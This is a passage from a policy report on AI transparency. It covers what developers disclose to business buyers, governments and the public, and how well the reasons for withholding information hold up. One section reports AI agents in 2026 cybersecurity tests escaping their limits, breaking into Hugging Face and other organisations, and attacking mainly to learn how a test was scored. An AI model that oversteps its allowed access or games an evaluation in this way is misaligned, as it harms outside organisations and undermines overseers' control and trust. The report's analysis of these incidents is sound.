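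Liability can also discourage disclosure. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks than about abilities partly because customers harmed by a known risk could sue.

A three-person start-up that pays by card lacks the bank's bargaining power and will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms, much as a consumer does. Consumers together may pay a developer far more than any bank does, but nobody negotiates for them.

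### What buyers receive

Anthropic lists the certifications that cover its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and takes requests for the documents through an online portal. These documents include SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects data. According to an unofficial guide, *Anthropic Trust Center* (2026), the portal offers a summary of the SOC 2 report, but readers must sign a non-disclosure agreement to get the full text.

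Other software companies do the same. Red e App's *The Trust Center* offers the company's audit report only to named purchasing and security staff, under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Some caution is reasonable, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help an attacker. But the evaluator METR has published its own *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) on its website. That report covers only the design of METR's controls on a single date, and METR is a less tempting target than Anthropic, so this doesn't prove that developers could safely publish everything, but they could probably publish more than a summary.

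Business customers can also get enforceable promises. Anthropic offers medical customers a business associate agreement, a contract that American health-privacy law requires when a supplier handles patients' records for a hospital. A patient who types their symptoms into the free version of Claude has no such contract. Large buyers can ask for warranties, contractual promises that certain facts are true, for example that the developer doesn't train on the customer's data. If a warranty is false, the buyer can claim compensation.

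In the EU, downstream providers can also request the information that Annex XII of the AI Act entitles them to. Google's *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact* serves the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers. Visitors select their role from a list that doesn't include members of the public. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* has a form for requesting the same kind of documentation.

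These documents still leave out a lot. A SOC 2 report covers how well a company guards data, so a hospital could read all of it without learning how often the model fails to recognise a description of a heart attack. Help Net Security points out that buyers usually can't see how a developer trained or built a model, so they rely on its documentation, its observed performance and their own monitoring. Businesses have an advantage here too, because a hospital, for example, can test the model on 500 old patient questions before letting anyone use it.

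### Do developers that sell to businesses publish more?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only public disclosures, so it doesn't measure what buyers learn in private, but it can show whether companies that sell to businesses also publish more. Wan and colleagues divided the 13 companies in the 2025 edition into three groups.

| Main customers | Companies | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
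| Businesses | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Amazon | 68 | 39–95 |
| Businesses and consumers | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, xAI | 30 | 14–46 |
| Consumers | Meta, Midjourney | 22.5 | 14–31 |

The business-facing companies scored more than twice as high as those that serve both markets. The gap was widest for what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, where they earned about five times as many points.

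The top group has only four companies, so one or two can change the result. Amazon, with 39 points, scored below both Anthropic and Google. The grouping is also rough. A company counts as serving both markets if it has an Android app and sells direct access to its flagship model, however little it earns from either.

Part of the gap also comes from how the researchers collected the information. All four business-facing companies wrote their own reports for the Index, which tends to raise scores. Of the seven companies that serve both markets, only Google and OpenAI did. Those two averaged 38, so the gap is smaller but still large when only companies that wrote their own reports are compared. Another company that sells to businesses refused to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for such companies. Its score might have lowered the business-facing group's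 average.

It still seems plausible that business customers learn more because they demand more information. IBM, for example, advertises its models with the line "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust", which suggests that its customers care about trust. Consumers can read whatever IBM publishes to satisfy those customers, but this doesn't help them much if their chatbot runs on another company's model.

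Business demand also improves disclosure more on some subjects than on others. A bank needs to know how to stop people from tricking its assistant, but it has little reason to ask how many translators have lost their jobs because of the model. Across all 13 companies, the best-covered subject was safeguards for people and firms using or building on the models, with 75% of the available points, three times the average for usage data.

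### What customers don't tell developers

Business customers also pass little information back to developers, so IBM and Writer know little about how customers use their models. If a hospital discovers that its assistant confuses two drugs, it can fix its own product without telling the developer, and the fault will remain in other hospitals' assistants.

Some customers use their bargaining power to limit developers' access to their data. According to PubKGroup, a contract clause proposed by the US government would forbid suppliers to use government data for training or commercial purposes and would restrict access to it. Such restrictions are sensible for tax records, but they can also make it harder for a developer to study how public bodies use its model. A contract could partly solve this by requiring customers to report serious faults and approximate usage figures without sharing any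 conversations.

### Do vendors inform buyers or advertise to them?

Local governments often buy AI from small software firms, and many have fewer experts than a bank does. In 2023, American state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which wrote a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions for vendors, such as what a product is for and how they trained and tested it. More than 300 public bodies have used the FactSheet.

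In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied whether the answers help buyers. They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and collected 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers separately scored each FactSheet on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and then settled their disagreements.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying what they showed.

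The answers about testing also lacked detail. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned some kind of measure. Another reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the test, so a city can't tell whether the questions were easy or hard. Asked about performance, one vendor said its product cut report-writing time by 70–90%. That figure is useful to a manager, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

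The interviews help explain these answers. The Coalition publishes FactSheets in a searchable register, and some vendors treated them as a way to find customers. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also feared that competitors would use the register or public-records requests to copy their methods. Others didn't have the information because they had built their products on another company's model, and that company hadn't told them what was in the training data.

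Judging by these 39 FactSheets, vendors tell buyers what a product is for, but the rest is mostly advertising. The sample is a small part of what hundreds of vendors have filed, and the scores measure how much a vendor wrote, not how much of it is true.

Vendors might well reveal more in private, since publicity was one of their concerns. The study can't show how much more, because it didn't compare the FactSheets with what the same vendors tell buyers under a non-disclosure agreement.

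Kuehnert and colleagues, who volunteered with the Coalition during the research, recommend treating a FactSheet as the start of a conversation and adding independent audits, trials or tests. Their advice seems right, but it favours buyers over residents, because a city official can ask a vendor what "internal testing" meant and delay the purchase until she gets an answer, while a resident can only read the form.

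### What the US government asks for as a customer

Federal agencies have to ask for certain documents whenever they buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The rules come from the White House budget office. Its director, Vought (2025), told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to check that the models they buy are truthful and politically neutral.

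At a minimum, an agency must request the developer's acceptable use policy, a model card, system card or data card, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the two principles. Every company in the 2025 Index already published its acceptable use policy, and many publish system cards, so this minimum gives officials little that the public lacks.

Agencies may ask for more, especially for chatbots that the public will use. They can request the methods and results of bias tests, the standing instructions that steer a model's answers, and the kinds of output that its filters block. They can also ask which training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. These questions should focus on truthfulness and neutrality, so agencies will rarely learn about accidents, jobs or energy from them.

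Agencies should make these requirements a condition of payment and can end the contract if a supplier refuses to fix a problem, which gives the government leverage. But Vought acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller depends on the developer's cooperation. He also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

The US Department of Energy has since written the rules into its mandatory purchasing policy (DOE, 2026). They will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them, and they don't apply to national security systems.

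The rules don't require agencies to publish what they receive. If a tax agency buys a chatbot and gets test results showing that it answers 8% of questions about deductions wrongly, the rules give taxpayers who rely on the chatbot no right to see that figure. They could file a freedom-of-information request, but federal agencies can withhold confidential commercial information.

The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has proposed a contract clause on how suppliers protect government data. It published a second draft on 17 June 2026, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Suppliers would have to report incidents within 72 hours. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the clause would also bind developers that have no direct contract with the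 government. This could help agencies that buy through resellers.

Suppliers have bargaining power too. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the clause's second draft exempts trade secrets from the duty to provide documentation. In August, when the clause was still a draft, PSC (2026), a trade association for federal contractors, welcomed several of the changes but called the duties it would place on developers of open-weight models unworkable.

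### Who can complain about a developer in the EU?

EU law lets downstream providers, whatever their bargaining power, complain to the European Commission if they think a model's developer has broken Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. They can use the form in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A start-up could complain that the developer never gave it the documentation it needs, failed to report a serious incident, or didn't publish a summary of its training data.

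To complain, the start-up has to identify itself and give reasons, with evidence if possible. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but a small firm may still hesitate to report a developer it depends on. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that the first year of enforcement will bring more orders to correct problems than large fines. He thinks having to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine would. If the AI Office ordered the developer to withdraw its model, the start-up that complained would lose the model its own product is built on.

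Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone complain about a finished AI system to the relevant authority, which must take the complaint into account (Springlex, *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, 2024). For products that the AI Office supervises directly, people can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, so a ChatGPT user could complain about ChatGPT.

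But the tool excludes complaints about developers' duties under Articles 53 to 55, even where the duty is to inform the public. If a developer never publishes its training summary, a software firm that builds on the model can file a formal complaint, but a novelist who wants to know whether the developer used her books can't use either form. She can still write to the AI Office. She can also complain to the company if she thinks it has broken its copyright commitments under the Code of Practice, and OpenAI has a form for this. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports about model developers, but only from people with a professional connection to them.

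## Who was told what after AI agents entered outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's broke into three organisations that the company didn't name.

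The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Who learned of it | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's models at three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Late May: a team saw agents getting internet access they weren't allowed. 27 June and 5 July: security alerts. 20 July: staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion | 24 July: a review had found all three cases, the earliest from April |
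| The affected organisations | 13–16 July: Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. 20 July: OpenAI told it whose agents were probably responsible | 27 July: Anthropic contacted all three and reached two, neither of which had noticed |
| Governments | By 16 July: Hugging Face told law enforcement about an attack by an unidentified AI. Before the announcement of 21 July: OpenAI told the European Commission | Before the announcement of 30 July: Anthropic told the European Commission |
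| The public | 16 July: Hugging Face described the attack. 21 July: OpenAI said its models were responsible. August: OpenAI disclosed the earlier warnings | 30 July: Anthropic described the three cases |

Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express. The officials didn't say when. OpenAI linked its incident to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day, so the Commission can't have known about that link for much more than a day before the public did. Anthropic published six days after finding its incidents, so the Commission had at most six days' notice of those. The officials also expected both companies to send more information, so the first briefings were incomplete.

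### What prompted each disclosure

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack publicly, without knowing which model had carried it out. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files their agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins after the attack, and that its own investigation had found an OpenAI address.

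OpenAI would probably have found the link even if Hugging Face had kept quiet, because a separate alert on 19 July led its staff to those files. But Hugging Face's announcement made it much harder for OpenAI to settle the matter privately, since thousands of people already wanted to know who was behind the attack.

Anthropic began looking for incidents of its own on 23 July because OpenAI had published its announcement two days before. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found all three incidents by the following day. If OpenAI had told only the Commission, Anthropic might not have looked until an official asked it to. Meta disclosed a similar case within days, and by October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was also citing incidents at Google DeepMind and at organisations that test models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic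 e OpenAI*.

Some private notices clearly helped. The two organisations that Anthropic reached could start repairing their systems. On 6 July, OpenAI told the software supplier JFrog about a flaw in JFrog's product, which gave the company time to work on a fix before attackers could read about the flaw.

Private notice does less for affected people who aren't notified directly. Anthropic's models reached several hundred rows of one organisation's live database. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names to protect them, so if those rows held customers' details, the customers will find out only if the organisation tells them. Code that one model left online ran on 15 systems, and Anthropic reported contacting only one system's owner, a security company.

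### What the first accounts left out

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary, and later accounts changed several of them.

| Subject | First account from OpenAI, 21 July | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | None mentioned | Signs in late May, alerts on 27 June and 5 July |
| Others affected | None named | The agents also used four accounts on four other services |
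| The main model | A "pre-release model" | A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
| Why the agents attacked | To obtain the answers to a test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |

The early warnings matter most, because a reader in July who didn't know about them would have thought the agents had surprised everyone. After the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff linked the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the alert of 5 July, staff shut down the software the agents had taken over, then restarted the tests two days later. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems that week.

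These facts came out in stages. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points that OpenAI had just added to its announcement, and said OpenAI was under significant pressure to publish more. OpenAI gave a fuller account at a security conference on 5 August. A few days later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff had taken weeks to notice the agents' behaviour. On 26 August, OpenAI reported that one team had seen some of it in late May, although the leaders who handled the July alert didn't understand how serious it was.

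The two documents OpenAI published that day differ slightly on this point. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have", which is closer to admitting a mistake. OpenAI deserves credit for volunteering this, since no outsider seems to have been in a position to reveal it, but the public waited five weeks for it.

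Hugging Face also had to correct its account. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it revised the stated length of the attack and its description of the datasets involved. On 30 July, it also clarified that the test's maintainers played no part in how OpenAI used the test. Anthropic made a small correction on 3 August. A law that demanded a full public account within a few days would therefore have produced some inaccurate accounts. Requiring a short early notice and a fuller report later would be more realistic, and is roughly what OpenAI did voluntarily.

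### What did OpenAI change in the outside review?

METR and Redwood Research, the two nonprofits that OpenAI invited to do a review, published it on the same day as OpenAI's report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how OpenAI influenced the text. OpenAI commented on drafts on 2 and 12 August and had the reviewers remove some figures and parts of some agents' names. Citing intellectual property, it also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version of the review had more than 100.

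The reviewers paraphrased some of the remaining passages and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, so readers can see where OpenAI's limit applied but not where its comments changed the emphasis or tone.

The scope OpenAI set probably shaped the review more than these edits did. The review covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, how OpenAI investigated it or what OpenAI planned to fix. They therefore couldn't look into why staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, which would be one of a regulator's first questions. OpenAI also asked them to consider whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour, which is a fair question but one whose answer could make the company look better.

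Until their last visit, the reviewers had about 285 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI estimated covered roughly 30% of the activity. On that visit they got a new set of 1,196 records, which brought the coverage to a bit over 90% of what the agents had posted to one another. OpenAI may have provided the fuller records partly because a published report might otherwise have noted that most of the evidence was missing, although it could also have wanted a thorough review for its own sake.

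The public learned from the review that around 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The reviewers also corrected the public account of the agents' motive, which Platformer's writer acknowledged having got wrong since July. The records were too long for people to read in full, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

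### Did the companies have to report the incidents?

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents already applied in July, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Both companies therefore told the Commission about the incidents before it could fine anyone for failing to report.

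In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI's incident involved two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, though OpenAI tested it with fewer safeguards, and the research prototype. If the prototype had acted alone, it would have been harder to argue that the incident involved a model on the EU market, and therefore that it was reportable. One of Anthropic's three incidents did involve only an internal research model.

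Some lawyers go further and say that the Act's research exemption covers all such testing, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico answered that the Commission won't apply the rules while a developer is testing a model, but that they do apply if the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

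The official's position seems reasonable, since an exemption for research shouldn't extend to breaking into another company. But it makes the duty depend on where the agents go. If they had entered only an Australian company, the developer might not have had to tell the AI Office, even though it had made the same mistake and could make it again. People familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. This argument would avoid the problem, because the developer would have broken the rules by preparing poorly, wherever the agents went.

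American law required less. OpenAI's incident fell outside California's SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), and no broad federal law applied. State laws on leaked personal data mainly require the organisation that held the data to notify people, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed the leak. Two of the organisations that Claude entered hadn't noticed until Anthropic contacted them.

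### From private briefings to formal requests

By 26 August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). This was its first regulatory step under the Act. The private briefings may have helped officials prepare, but the companies' public announcements could also have given them the idea.

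OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests about the incidents, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites.

Bloomberg reported that in October the Commission asked for more details of the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. It also wants to know how many incidents there were and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. If officials were still asking for some basic facts in October, the confidential briefings in July may not have told them much more than the companies told everyone.

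Companies have more reason to answer a formal request fully. The Commission can fine a company that doesn't reply or that gives incomplete or misleading information, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it, including its source code. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises developers to check their replies for accuracy and have lawyers review them. These checks should reduce mistakes, but they may also make companies less candid than they were by phone in July.

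The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, after sending each two requests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. If the Commission finds that a company broke the rules, it can fine the company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

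The public knows about the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic mostly from unnamed officials. Virkkunen said in a speech on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, but she didn't name the companies. The replies are confidential. If the Commission publishes a decision, outsiders may be able to tell whether the two companies gave it any important facts that they had left out of their own reports.

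## What reasons are given for withholding information, and how well do they hold?

The European Commission can't simply publish OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, because Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets and inspections. Companies and governments also defend confidentiality on grounds of security, candour, privacy, cost and free speech. Each is a good reason to withhold some kinds of information, but people often use it to withhold other kinds too.

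### Trade secrets

The 2025 Transparency Index recorded what companies wrote when they didn't disclose something. Anthropic gave the same answer on 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This repeated answer doesn't show how a rival would benefit from any particular disclosure. Amazon acknowledged that it didn't disclose the information on 33 indicators, and Google did so on 30.

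Google was more specific, and Wan and colleagues list its reasons.

| What Google withholds | Reason it gives |
|---|---|
| Training data and how it got them | Attackers could plant harmful material in its sources |
| Computing power and model architecture | Trade secrets, and the risk of reverse engineering |
| Total cost of development | Highly confidential business information |
| Environmental impact | The industry has no standard way to report it |
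| Some distribution channels and effects of use | They are complex to measure |

Google says here that its environmental impact and the effects of its models are hard to measure or report, not that they are trade secrets.

The best argument for secrecy is about computing power. Google argues that a rival could work out its approach by combining several harmless-looking numbers, and arithmetic supports this. Suppose a company reveals that the chips in a training run used 50 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. If each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, the chips ran for about 71 million hours in total. At 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, the run took about 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training operations equal six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. If the company also reveals that its model has a trillion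 parameters, a rival can estimate that it trained on about 17 trillion tokens.

This would tell the rival how big the run was, but not which data the company chose or how it cleaned them. Rivals already have a rough idea of the size, because the research group Epoch AI estimates the computing power used to train leading models from outside the companies. The argument also works only for figures about a particular model's training, and not for figures such as the number of users, which don't reveal a model's architecture.

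IBM is a counterexample, with 95 points overall and all 34 of the points for what goes into a model. It disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. But IBM doesn't face the same competition as Google. It releases its weights, so rivals can already study the model, and its business customers reward openness. Wan and colleagues note that the models thought to use the most computing power come from the most secretive developers, who may have more to lose. IBM's score shows that a developer can publish nearly everything and stay in business, but not that Google could do so without losing much.

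Four leading developers have each published something that others withhold, which shows that a leading developer can disclose it. Anthropic publishes which tasks people give Claude, OpenAI has published its weekly users and its estimates of mental-health crises, Google publishes the energy use of an average prompt, and Meta publishes its training emissions. Because the scores vary so much, Wan and colleagues similarly attribute most of the differences to companies' own choices.

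Some companies may also withhold information more because they fear lawsuits than because they fear competitors. Wan and colleagues think copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one of them. A company can call its data proprietary whether it is worried about competitors or about being sued.

### Findings that would help attackers

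In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and said they wouldn't publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

The security argument for withholding information is about as strong here as it gets. The same mathematics may protect millions of websites, whose owners will need months or years to replace it. If the companies published a working method for breaking it now, criminals could use that method before most owners had replaced the mathematics.

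Anthropic has published less dangerous findings of this kind. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that in November, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its results on lattice cryptography, the basis of some newer standards, and then published them. Outside experts found that the proposed attack would take more computation than known attacks. Anthropic's decisions in these three cases seem to have matched the size of the danger, as we should want from a company that cites security.

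The confidential period in November had drawbacks too. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* gives a timeline in which rumours of a "bombshell" spread for five days before Anthropic published. Someone who had been briefed posted the paper's title in scrambled form, and others soon unscrambled it. Knodel wishes everyone had waited patiently. That would have been better, but someone who runs a bank's servers couldn't have known whether it was safe to wait.

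AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing such research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she argues for careful disclosure but says nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic cite this argument in defence of their research. It also limits how much secrecy can achieve, because if other people will find the same weaknesses, withholding the method only gives people time to repair them.

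People can use that time only if somebody warns them. The NSA issued a warning on 2 December, announcing that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. It also said that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). A hospital whose records must stay private for 30 years therefore needs an early warning, but it can start moving to the newer standards, which the two companies say these weaknesses don't affect, without knowing the mathematics.

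Some of what the companies withheld is harder to defend. Their statement doesn't name the vulnerable cryptography, so a hospital with a small budget can't use the statement to decide which systems to replace first. But naming the cryptography would also tell attackers where to look. The companies also withheld the dates of the discoveries, which would probably help attackers very little. Without those dates, outsiders can't check the companies' claim that they told the government promptly.

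Security is a good reason to withhold attack methods, details of safeguards and some results of weapons tests, but it doesn't usually justify complete silence. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index describe how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Google's worry that attackers could plant material in its training data is a good reason to withhold a list of websites, but a much weaker reason to withhold the share of the data that is in Spanish. It's also hard to see how knowing that 0.15% of a system's users showed signs of suicidal planning would help anyone attack it.

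### Do people report more when reports stay confidential?

The AI Act and SB 53 keep incident reports confidential. Supporters of confidentiality expect it to make companies more candid, and they often cite aviation as an example.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, began collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since sent it more than two million. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA usually won't impose a penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

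This is good evidence that confidentiality can make people more candid. However, NASA mainly keeps the reporter's identity confidential. It removes names and other identifying details, then publishes many of the reports in a database where anyone can read about near misses. When a plane crashes, a separate agency investigates and publishes its findings, usually naming the airline.

AI laws have copied the confidentiality of aviation's reporting system but not most of its other features. The AI Office receives incident reports and can also fine the companies that send them, the same arrangement that discouraged pilots from reporting in 1975. Neither the EU nor California requires anyone to publish the individual reports with the names removed. Anonymizing reports would also be harder for AI. Thousands of crews fly similar planes, but there are only a few frontier developers, so readers could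 often guess which one a report was about, as with California's yearly summary.

A closer comparison is the safety data that airlines voluntarily give the FAA. American law lets the FAA keep these data confidential if publishing them would discourage airlines from sharing them. This supports confidentiality for information an AI company wouldn't otherwise have to reveal, such as a near miss its own staff caught.

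The events of July 2026 are some evidence against the idea that companies will only share information privately. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their agents' break-ins within days of finding them, though OpenAI did not disclose its early warnings until five weeks later. Other companies may be less willing to do the same now that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings against both companies.

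The argument that confidentiality encourages candour applies most when someone has to decide whether to admit a mistake. It barely applies to routine statistics such as user numbers and electricity use, which are recorded automatically.

### Users' privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so developers are right not to publish the conversations. Removing the names isn't enough to protect users' privacy. In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users and replaced each name with a number. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches.

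Companies can avoid most of this by publishing totals. To study usage, Anthropic has Claude summarise each conversation without identifying details, then groups similar summaries and drops groups that come from too few people. Readers can learn that many people ask for help with code without seeing anyone's question.

Totals can still expose people if the groups are small. Suppose a company reports that 40 people in a town asked about a rare disease, and that 37 were under 65. A reader can work out that three were 65 or older, and in a small town the neighbours might guess who. Likewise, if only one airline in a country uses a model, a figure for that country's airlines describes a single company. The developer can solve this by reporting on larger areas or broader industries, though readers will then learn less about their own town.

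Privacy is a strong reason to withhold conversations and very detailed tables, but a weak one for withholding national figures. Withholding the underlying data makes the totals harder for outsiders to check, as with OpenAI's crisis estimates.

### Small firms and misunderstood figures

Perault argues in *AI Model Facts* that disclosure rules hurt start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in start-ups, published the article. Because a company can be punished for an inaccurate or incomplete disclosure, it has to pay people to collect and check the information. A large company may have thousands of lawyers to do this, while a start-up may have none. If each American state requires different disclosures, the start-up could spend its time on forms while the large company gains market share.

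These costs are real, but legislators can exempt small firms, as SB 53 exempts them from most of its duties. The cost also depends on what the law requires. A start-up probably already counts its users, if only to show investors, whereas a risk assessment could take an engineer weeks. Small developers such as the Swiss AI Initiative have filled in the EU's training-data template.

Perault suggests that developers publish a short fact sheet instead. It could list the model's release date and knowledge cutoff, the languages it supports, the company's location, links to its terms of service, and its scores on standard tests. The sheet would take little work to produce and would help someone choosing a chatbot. But it wouldn't show how the chatbot affects people, and most of the information is already easy to find.

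Another objection is that people will misunderstand the figures. Google's remarks about measurement are a version of this, and so is OpenAI's warning that its crisis estimates include some false positives. The strongest version is that publication hurts companies that look for problems and report them honestly. Suppose one company looks carefully for misuse and finds 10,000 cases, while a rival of the same size barely looks and finds 500. A newspaper could easily report that the first company's model is 20 times as dangerous, and that company may then look less carefully the next year.

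I think this is a good argument against publishing a number without context. But the public already misunderstands AI's effects, and when a company publishes nothing, people are left to guess from the latest tragedy in the news. A law could require every large developer to count in the same way and report how thoroughly it searched. Google's point that there is no standard method for environmental reporting is likewise a reason to create one.

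### Can the US government force companies to publish?

In the United States, a company can also argue that a disclosure law is unconstitutional. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property, which can include trade secrets, without compensation.

xAI has used both amendments against AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover matters such as where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets are valuable because they aren't public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).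 It has a point in principle, since a company can't make a secret secret again if it later wins in court.

On 5 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had argued in general terms, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. For example, xAI hadn't shown that its methods of cleaning data were distinctive, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their training data summaries, which weakened xAI's case.

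California's AI training data transparency law (AB 2013) doesn't require much detail. An illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok trained on her drawings might learn a dataset's name and when the company collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, also calls the law modest, but thinks xAI's legal challenge is worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews.

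Mondaq considers the law's effect on older models worth watching because companies built them before they knew about the rule. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 pesticide case. It held that the government could owe a company compensation for revealing secrets submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality, but generally not if the company knew in advance that the government might reveal them. A disclosure requirement is therefore less likely to lead to a valid claim for compensation if legislators announce it before AI companies build the models it covers.

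### Facts, opinions and the First Amendment

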